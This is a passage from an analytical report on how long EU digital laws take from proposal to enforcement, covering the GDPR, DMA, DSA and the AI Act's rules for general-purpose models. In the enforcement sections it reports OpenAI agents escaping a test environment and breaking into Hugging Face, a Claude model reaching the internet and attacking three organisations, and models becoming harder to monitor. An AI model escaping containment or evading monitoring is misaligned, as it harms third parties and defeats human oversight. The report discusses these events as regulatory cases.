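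Elections also affect when laws pass. Lawmakers passed most of the 2019-2024 Commission's financial proposals in its final year, many of them in a rush before Parliament's last session in April 2024. Eighteen of that Commission's proposals missed the session and had to wait for the next Parliament, along with four older ones, including a deposit insurance scheme from 2015. Parliament approved both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2024, about three months before the election.

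### Proposals that never became law

A table of adopted laws makes the process look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out the proposals that failed. Across the EU's whole history, less than 6% of the proposals in Ovádek's data (1,773 of 31,018) were withdrawn, rejected, replaced or otherwise never adopted. But most of the 31,018 were proposals for decisions, many of them routine.

*European Parliament Ninth parliamentary term recap* (Pliauskaite, 2024) selected 17 digital files that matter for data protection and were before Parliament between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2025, lawmakers had adopted 13, the Commission had abandoned two, and two were still under negotiation. For the 13 adopted files, the median time from proposal to entry into force was about 27 months. Counting all 17, it took about 30 months for half to enter into force. Including the four unadopted files therefore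 does not change the typical duration much. It matters more for estimating the chance that a proposal becomes law at all, which a forecaster looking only at the 13 would put at 100%.

Of the failed proposals on the list, the ePrivacy Regulation was pending the longest. The Commission proposed it on 10 January 2017 to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which also covers website cookies. The proposal had the same application date as the GDPR, 25 May 2018. Lawmakers missed that date and never set another, and in February 2025, eight years after proposing the regulation, the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. The 2002 directive still applies. A company that had postponed redesigning its cookie banners until the new rules were clear would have spent those years waiting for rules that were never adopted.

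The AI Liability Directive failed faster. The Commission proposed it on 28 September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. Formal negotiations had not started in July 2024, according to Pliauskaite. Beglinger LPC's *Overview EU Digital Regulation* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 11 February 2025, a little over 28 months after the proposal. The Data Act took less time than that to enter into force. For AI developers, the withdrawal left in place national liability law and a revised directive on defective products that also covers software.

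The regulation on child sexual abuse material, which the Commission proposed on 11 May 2022, stalled in the Council, as the GDPR had. Critics objected that it could force messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament had its negotiating position in November 2023, but the governments agreed on theirs only in November 2025, so negotiations between the two could not start until 42 months after the proposal. The AI Act became law about 39 months after it was proposed.

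### Forecasting a new law

If the Commission proposed a law on AI agents in January 2027, the law would apply from about June 2029 at the DMA's pace and from about May 2033 at the GDPR's. There is also perhaps a one-in-five chance that it would never become law. Because the two dates are four years apart, a developer can do little more than avoid commitments that any plausible version of the law would ruin.

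The time a law takes varies much less after negotiators reach a deal. In four of the six laws (the DMA, the DSA, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act), the deal came 15 or 16 months after the proposal, while the AI Act took 32 months and the GDPR 47. All six were signed 4 to 11 months after the deal. The deal also normally sets the lead time before the law applies, which ranged from 6 months after entry into force (the DMA) to 36 (the Cyber Resilience Act).

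At the ordinary pace, the imaginary law would reach a deal in the spring of 2028 and be signed late that year, well before the European elections of June 2029. At the AI Act's pace, the deal would come after the elections, once a new Parliament and Commission had taken office. The forecast should therefore have two peaks, one before the election and one a year or more after it. Averaging the two would give a date around the election, when Parliament is not in session and very little gets passed. By the end of 2028, a company would have a good idea which timeline to expect.

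The publication date remains somewhat uncertain even after Parliament votes. In Clifford Chance's sample, the time from that vote to publication ranged from less than a month to almost nine months. The Cyber Resilience Act was near the top of the range. According to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, Parliament voted for the act in March 2024 and approved a corrected text in September, and the Council approved it on 10 October. It was published on 20 November.

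Experts' predictions at this stage were slightly off, some too late and some too early. When Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016, Mondaq (2016) predicted publication in June, but the law was published on 4 May. In March 2024, Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) predicted that the AI Act would be published in May and its first bans would apply from December. The Act was published in July, which delayed the bans to February 2025 because the law's dates depended on when it entered into force.

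A two-month difference can matter for a model launch, though it hardly matters for building a data centre. The AI Act gives GPAI models launched before a cut-off in August 2025 two extra years to comply. If the Act had entered into force in early June 2024, as the forecast allowed, the cut-off would have fallen in early June 2025, and a model launched that July would have had to comply at once.

### Duties that start on designation

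Some duties have no fixed date because they begin only after the Commission has designated a company or service. Under European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the main duties apply to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. The law presumes that a company is one if it meets two tests:

- It has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
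- That service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets both has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The duties begin six months after designation, so the whole process takes about ten months. The first round kept to this schedule. The law applied from 2 May 2023, and companies had to notify by 3 July, according to Agence Europe's *DMA, digital marketplace legislation rules come into force* (2022). The Commission designated six gatekeepers in September, which gave them until March 2024 to comply. Their duties therefore began 39 months after the proposal, compared with the 29 months shown in the table.

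This timeline is fairly predictable for a large, established company, which knows its own user numbers better than the Commission does. It is less predictable for companies near the edge of the definition. A company that meets the thresholds can argue that it should not count as a gatekeeper, and the Commission can investigate and designate one that falls below them. The social network X successfully argued against designation, and the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission concluded in October 2024 that X did not qualify.

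It is unclear which DMA category chatbots belong to. The law lists ten kinds of service, which include "virtual assistants" but not generative AI. It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes questions or tasks, including written ones, and on that basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books flights through other companies' services seems to fit this definition, but one that only answers questions probably does not. A developer may therefore bring its chatbot closer to the DMA's scope by adding a feature.

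The DSA works similarly. It puts its heaviest duties, such as yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. The Commission designated the first group in April 2023, so their duties started in late August, almost six months before the law's general application date. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the article that allowed this. The duties of the DSA's largest platforms therefore started before the main date in the table, while those of the DMA's gatekeepers started after it.

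The DSA sets no deadline by which the Commission must designate a service that has passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million such users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months to September. At the end of 2025, the Commission was still examining whether and how to designate ChatGPT. OpenAI could see well in advance that it would pass the threshold, but it could not work out from the law when the four months would start, or whether the duties would cover only the search function or the whole chatbot.

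### Slow enforcement of the GDPR

A duty can apply for years before a regulator enforces it against a particular company. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Google and three services of what is now Meta, arguing that the companies forced users to consent. The French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months later. The Irish authority announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, and fined Meta €390 million.

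Much of the difference came from the one-stop shop. The French authority could act alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. The Irish authority led the Meta case because Meta's European headquarters were in Dublin. Several of its counterparts in other countries objected to its draft decisions, and the European board had to settle the dispute. The compromise that had helped end the deadlock in the Council thus made enforcement slower and harder to predict. Where a developer puts its European headquarters affects who will investigate it and how long this might take.

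Lawmakers have tried to fix this with a separate regulation on cross-border cases. It requires authorities to resolve simple cases within 12 months and complex ones within 15, and allows extensions only in exceptional circumstances (Stieffatre, *European Parliament approves targeted revision of certain procedural rules of GDPR regulation*). It also sets common rules for how authorities handle complaints and cooperate, and gives clearer rights to complainants and companies under investigation.

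The Commission proposed the regulation on 4 July 2023 and the institutions signed it on 26 November 2025, according to EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2023/0202/COD*. That took almost 29 months, about the normal time for a digital law, even though the text mostly concerns procedure. It applies from April 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR began to apply. Its deadlines bind only the authorities, so a company that loses can still go to court and wait several more years for a final ruling.

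## The AI Act's rules for frontier models: from first draft to enforcement

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules specifically for developers of large language models, such as OpenAI. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a tool for sorting job applications was high-risk because its maker sold it for that use. A large language model has no single intended purpose, so its developer would have had few duties unless the developer itself sold the model for one of the listed high-risk uses. The gap was understandable at the time, because GPT-3, the best-known large language model, was less than a year old and developers had to join a waiting list to use it.

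The Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service notes. They changed their positions several times before agreeing on it.

### Six versions in under three years

| Date | Text | What it asked of the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nothing specific |
| November 2021 | Draft by the Council's Slovenian presidency | Nothing merely for offering one; the duties fell on whoever gave it a high-risk purpose |
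| December 2022 | Council's general approach | High-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later, if the system could serve a high-risk purpose |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk management, data checks, documentation and registration for every "foundation model", plus a summary of copyrighted training data for generative ones |
| November 2023 | Joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Self-regulation through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first |
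| December 2023 | Political deal | Documentation and copyright duties for all GPAI models, and risk duties for the most capable |

The Council was therefore the first to address these models, initially mainly to exempt their developers. The French presidency, which took over in January 2022, reversed that approach, and the ministers' text of 6 December 2022 kept the change. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the text. The Commission was to work out, within 18 months of entry into force, how requirements designed for finished products could apply to a general-purpose system, so developers could tell from the text that they would probably have duties but not what those duties would be.

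Parliament wrote its version after ChatGPT had become famous. It put the duties in the law itself and applied them to every foundation model, whatever its size.

By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a compromise with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 10 November the talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding duties for foundation models. They argued that the risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. They also wanted to protect two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with much richer American rivals.

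Parliament's negotiators had a good answer to the first argument. If the developer of a model has no duties, a small company that builds a hiring tool on it has to answer for faults it cannot find or fix, because it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The argument about start-ups was harder to answer, but the tiers partly addressed it, because a smaller European model would avoid the heaviest duties.

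Negotiators reached the deal after three days of talks in December. Parliament got binding duties, and the three governments got a law that states most of them in a few general sentences and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Three weeks earlier, it was still unclear whether frontier developers would have any binding duties.

### Why 10^25

The compromise needed a line between the most capable models and the rest. Negotiators chose the amount of computation used in training because it tends to rise with capability and because a developer can work it out before it has trained the model. A common approximation for a standard language model is

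$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. With half as many parameters it would take 6 × 10^24 and fall below.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure that a US executive order of 30 October 2023 had used for a reporting duty. The Commission explained at the time that its threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models, while the US threshold would probably have captured neither. Lawmakers seem to have chosen a threshold just below the frontier at the time. The Act's recitals describe it as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as technology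 changes, and contain no calculation that links it to a level of danger.

The number of models above the threshold grew quickly, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. The threshold is still the most predictable part of the chapter, because a developer can tell months in advance whether its next model will cross it.

### The duties and the fines

Every provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

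A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

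The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph also points out that the maximum percentage is lower than under the GDPR (4%) or the DSA (6%), but that the Commission imposes the fine directly, so the national disputes that slowed the GDPR cases should not recur.

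### Dates that held

The GPAI duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Older ("legacy") models still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A 2025 document of the Council of the EU gave 2 August 2027 as the date by which all of the Act's rules would apply. Lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, but the law firm WSGR confirms that the amending law did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for GPAI models.

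In early July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's, called for a two-year pause that would have covered the GPAI duties too. The Commission refused, partly because the duties were due to take effect in a month and moving them would have taken a new law. The GPAI rules also depended on fewer people, since they needed one code of practice and one enforcer, while the high-risk rules needed a set of technical standards and prepared authorities in 27 countries.

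For the first year, developers had duties that nobody could enforce. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent experts in the meantime. The panel appears to have done little to fill the gap, since the Commission's announcement of 30 July 2026 describes its first meeting as recent.

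Two cases suggest how far developers complied during that year. The Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that such access would become mandatory in August, Agence Europe reported. Many developers also published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anybody can check whether a company has published that summary, so developers may well have treated the less visible duties at least as casually. A company that planned around the enforcement date instead of the date the duties legally applied lost little.

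It is less clear which models count as legacy models than when the rules apply to them. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything a provider builds on one large training run is the same model. A new version released in 2026 could therefore count as a legacy model if its developer made it by further training a model from early 2025. The guidelines also do not require a provider to retrain an old model if it cannot reconstruct what it did years earlier, as long as it discloses and justifies the gaps. WSGR advises providers to establish which of their models the duties already cover and to document why, which suggests that this is not always obvious.

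### A code ten weeks late

The Code of Practice contains most of what a developer needs to know in practice. The Act required it to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties began. The Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied. It published guidelines on who counts as a provider on 18 July and the template for the training-data summary on 24 July, nine days before companies had to use it. The Commission declared the Code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

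Three weeks is far too short to set up a risk-management process from scratch, but the large developers had a head start. They had taken part in the drafting, and three public drafts had appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. They also had almost 13 months between publication and the first possible fine. The delay probably hurt smaller providers more, since they had fewer people to follow the drafts.

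The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only providers of models with systemic risk need the third. The Code makes the Act's requirements more precise. For example, the Act requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code gives the provider two days after learning of an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. A signatory also writes a safety framework that sets out in advance which risks it would accept, and then reports to the AI Office on each model it releases. The company chooses much of the framework's content, so the Code is much more exact about procedure than about how safe a model has to be.

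### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for signing. First, it argued that developers should have to document how they identify and reduce risks, and that the Code's safety frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of internal safety rules. Second, it liked the Code's flexibility, and said it had revised its own policy several times in almost two years as it learned what worked. These reasons fit its commercial position, because a company that already has such a policy pays little to sign, while its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

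Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, because the Code specifies many steps that the Act does not mention, but a voluntary document cannot add to anyone's legal duties. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker still, because Meta has the same statutory duties without the Code and now has to work out for itself how to meet them.

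Meta may have had another reason to refuse, although Kaplan did not put it this way. Meta had built its reputation in AI on models whose weights anyone could download. A developer has much more difficulty monitoring how people use such a model, or fixing it after release, and several of the Code's safety measures depend on such monitoring and fixes.

According to Christoph, the Commission promises signatories of the Code "increased trust" in its guidelines, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. The Code therefore affects how predictable enforcement is as well as the content of the rules, because a signatory knows which document the AI Office will measure it against.

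### No standard to rely on

The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that signing the Code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for GPAI models.

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a standard in practice, but the two would work differently in a dispute. Suppose a developer tests its model exactly as the Code describes, and somebody then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the authorities would have to presume that it had complied unless they could show otherwise. Because it followed the Code instead, it can cite its signature and reports, and the AI Office may well be lenient, but the Office could still conclude that the testing was inadequate.

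A standard is also unlikely soon. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the first appeared in October 2026, 41 months later. If it requested one for GPAI models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the standard would be ready in mid-2030. By then, test methods that experts agreed on in 2027 could be useless for frontier models, but developers who followed them would still have a presumption of conformity.

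### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office explained in advance how it would use its new powers. For a year, it had held informal talks with providers, called technical compliance dialogues. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it called these talks its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue and might intensify. It would use formal powers if the talks were not enough.

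The Commission can first request documents, then evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering such measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and it closes the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle in the same way.

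The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its name suggests. Euractiv reported that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies on copyright, choosing those that had not published their training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

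OpenAI and Anthropic were the obvious companies to ask. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Yet Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not confirm whether either company had received a request. He said in the same briefing that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

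Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). By 12 October Virkkunen had confirmed that both companies and several Chinese ones had received requests (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

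Most recently, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

So far the AI Office has acted quickly and in the order it announced. A developer could have predicted in July 2026 that talks would come first and formal questions second. The outcome of a case is much harder to predict, because there is no precedent under the Act. The DSA offers a rough guide to the pace. The heaviest DSA duties began for the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X that December, and it fined X €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine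 around the beginning of 2029.

Shortages of money and staff could slow enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants 38 more for enforcement, but that depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it fined Google €890 million under the DMA in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. A developer trying to predict how strictly the Commission will apply the AI Act therefore also has to consider trade policy.

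### Does the Act cover an escape from the lab?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from testing environments. The Act exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape in this way.

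The Act's text supports both sides to some extent. The exemption is broad, although it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the article on systemic risk requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading seems stronger if the model was already on sale in the EU when the tests took place than if it was an unreleased prototype. Either way, in the summer of 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, two well-advised companies could not have been sure whether it covered one of the most serious kinds of incident that can occur in their laboratories.

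### Fourteen model generations later

Between the proposal in April 2021 and the start of enforcement in August 2026, four large developers released at least 14 model generations, counting only whole version numbers. Eight of those generations came after the political deal.

| Developer | Generations between proposal and enforcement | Of these, after the deal of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 (Claude 1 to 5) | 3 |
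| Meta | 4 (Llama 1 to 4) | 2 |
| Google | 3 (Gemini 1 to 3) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 (GPT-4 and GPT-5) | 1 |

Version numbers are partly marketing, and the count leaves out some of the largest changes. It omits OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which introduced models that reason at length before they answer but had no whole number in the GPT series.

A law this slow is arguably out of date by the time it arrives. The 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to rebuild part of it during the negotiations. The compute threshold is also dated, because it counts operations in training, while reasoning models get much of their ability from the computation they use to answer each question. A model below the threshold can now do things that only models far above it could do in 2023. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but the developer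 then loses the advance warning that made the threshold useful.

The opposite reading is that the law set out general duties and left the changeable parts to a code that experts can revise. Virkkunen takes this view, and argued in October 2026 that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She is not a neutral judge, because her own department enforces the law, but some evidence supports her. A year before the Hugging Face break-in, the Code listed loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must assess, and the Commission could ask about hard-to-monitor models without any change in the law. The Commission says it also consulted its expert panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and AI that improves itself.

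The second reading fits the general duties better, and the first fits the parts that lawmakers made precise or took from product-safety law. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk has worked for agents that nobody had in mind in 2023. The research exemption comes from the Act's original idea that regulation starts when somebody puts an AI system on the market. That idea is a poor fit for models that can cause damage before anyone has sold them.

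But developers cannot fully know in advance what an adaptable rule will require. The duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" may require different tests in 2028 than in 2026, and the Code provides for a review at least every two years. A fixed list of tests would be easier to plan for but would probably be obsolete within a year or two. Frontier developers can handle some of this uncertainty more easily than most companies because they rewrite their own safety policies about as often. The research exemption is different because no revision of the Code can settle what the Act covers. If the Commission brings a case and the companies contest it, the EU's courts will have to decide, probably several model generations after the models that escaped the rules.

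## How the AI Act's high-risk dates were changed after adoption

As published in July 2024, the AI Act set two dates for its high-risk rules. AI systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, had to comply from 2 August 2026. AI systems in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices and lifts, had until 2 August 2027. A law postponing both dates entered into force in July 2026, six days before the first date.

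### The missing standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. That deadline would have given companies about 15 months to apply the standards. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, the two bodies reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision replaced the original request, whose deadline had already passed, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC had ten weeks to finish standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.

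Few people can have expected the standards to be ready on time. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which contains the standards committee's slides for national officials, projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, around when the high-risk rules were due to start. The slides also gave the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision.

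The committee said the delay arose because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, experts from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of these experts had never drafted a standard before. Starting early may also have added to the delay. The Commission based its 2023 request on a proposal that lawmakers were still rewriting, so it later had to revise the request to match the final law.

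In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target, which was after the rules were then due to start.

The two bodies approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and had published it by the end of July. The presumption of compliance began only when the Official Journal listed the standard in October. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

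EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures and records a company needs to develop and maintain a high-risk system properly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks. The standard does not specify how accurate a system must be or what counts as good training data, which are separate subjects on the Commission's list.

Others missed their deadlines too:

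| What companies needed | Who was responsible | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | April 2025, then 31 August 2025 | First one took legal effect on 14 October 2026 |
| National authorities to enforce the rules | Member states | 2 August 2025 | Delays in designating them, as the Commission acknowledged in November 2025 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | The Commission | 2 February 2026 | Commission still consulting on them in July 2026 |

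The guidelines in the last row may have mattered most to companies unsure whether their products were high-risk, because they could not tell whether they needed to do anything. A company that lacked only a standard could at least read the statute and try to comply. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports that the Commission extended its consultation on classification to 23 July 2026, ten days before the original start date.

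### The campaign to stop the clock

In July 2025, European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, wrote to the Commission asking it to "stop the clock" for two years. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. The EU had already passed a "stop-the-clock" directive in April 2025, only seven weeks after the Commission proposed it. That directive postponed sustainability reporting for many companies by two years.

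The Commission refused within days. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July.

In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, backed part of the companies' request. He had written a report for the Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, which gave his opinion more weight in Brussels than another industry letter. He thought the AI Act's first stages, including the GPAI rules, had gone fairly smoothly, but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

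The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's statement. Its plan was closer to Draghi's request than to the companies', since it left the GPAI dates unchanged and delayed the high-risk rules by at most 16 months, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) noted.

It's hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. The standards bodies had reported delays ten months before the chief executives' letter, and by the autumn of 2025 their own forecast made the August 2026 date hard to defend, so the Commission would have had a reason to postpone even without the letter. But the Commission already knew about the delays when it ruled out a pause in July, and by November the official facts had changed little while political pressure had grown. Most likely, the late standards made a postponement reasonable and the campaign made it easier to propose.

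The Commission's proposal gives only the first half of that explanation. It cites consultations that drew several hundred responses and warns that missing standards, guidance and authorities could raise costs and slow innovation. It estimates that the whole package of amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million, a modest sum across the EU. The Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. Parliament and the Council soon chose another option, replacing the Commission's method of setting the new dates.

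### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

The Commission proposed that the new start dates depend on when it decided that companies had adequate support, such as standards or guidelines. The Annex III rules would start six months after that decision and the Annex I rules 12 months after it. If the Commission made no such decision, the Annex III rules would still start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028.

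Tying the date to the standards was sensible in principle, because it would guarantee companies some time to use them and nobody would have to reopen the law if they were late. But the Commission's version would have made planning difficult. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the trigger was a Commission decision that the available measures were adequate, not just the availability of standards. A company can check whether the Official Journal has listed a standard, but it can't easily predict when officials will consider the standards and guidelines good enough, particularly when the same officials write the guidelines.

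If the Commission had made its decision on 14 October 2026, when the first standard took effect, the Annex III rules would have started in mid-April 2027. If it had waited for most of the other standards, the rules might not have started until December. A provider of hiring software would have had to prepare for the April date and might then have found that it had eight more months. The trigger also guaranteed Annex III providers only six months' notice, which is short for a company that has to change how it collects data or tests its product.

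SCL, a British association for technology law, warned two days after the proposal that the uncertain timing could make things more complex (*European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, 2025). Parliament put fixed dates in its position "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council presidency also promised greater legal certainty when EU governments agreed their position in March 2026.

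Lawmakers chose 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the fixed dates, the latest the Commission had proposed. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, which probably made the change easy to agree on. It also removed the possibility, which some may have wanted, of the rules starting as soon as the standards were ready.

Fixed dates also bring back the original problem, because the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. But recitals explain a law and impose no duties of their own, and nothing happens automatically if the Commission is late.

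### From proposal to publication in eight months

The Commission had put the AI amendments in one proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and its changes to data and privacy law in another. Lawmakers could therefore pass the AI amendments without waiting for the other changes. They had to act quickly because the old deadline was 256 days after the proposal, and the major digital laws had taken at least 21 months.

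The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament adopted its own by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators hoped to reach a deal in late April, but Mondaq reports that they could not agree on the products in Annex I. The dispute was about how the AI Act should fit with safety laws that already covered those products. It had little to do with the new dates, but it delayed agreement on them because both issues were in the same bill.

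They reached a deal on 7 May, 87 days before the old deadline. Reports differ on when the law was "adopted", partly because several later steps could count as adoption. According to the institutions' records, Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

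The amending law had less support in Parliament's final vote than in its first. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. Under the usual twenty-day rule, the law would have entered into force on 13 August, after the high-risk rules had already applied for 11 days. Lawmakers avoided this by making the law take effect on the third day after publication.

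7 May was probably the first day a company could safely rely on the postponement. In the earlier example, a firm should stop preparing only once it is about 94% sure of a postponement, and a company was unlikely to be that sure while Parliament and the Council were still arguing. Any provider that needed more than three months to prepare therefore had to start spending before it knew the outcome.

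### The old and new dates

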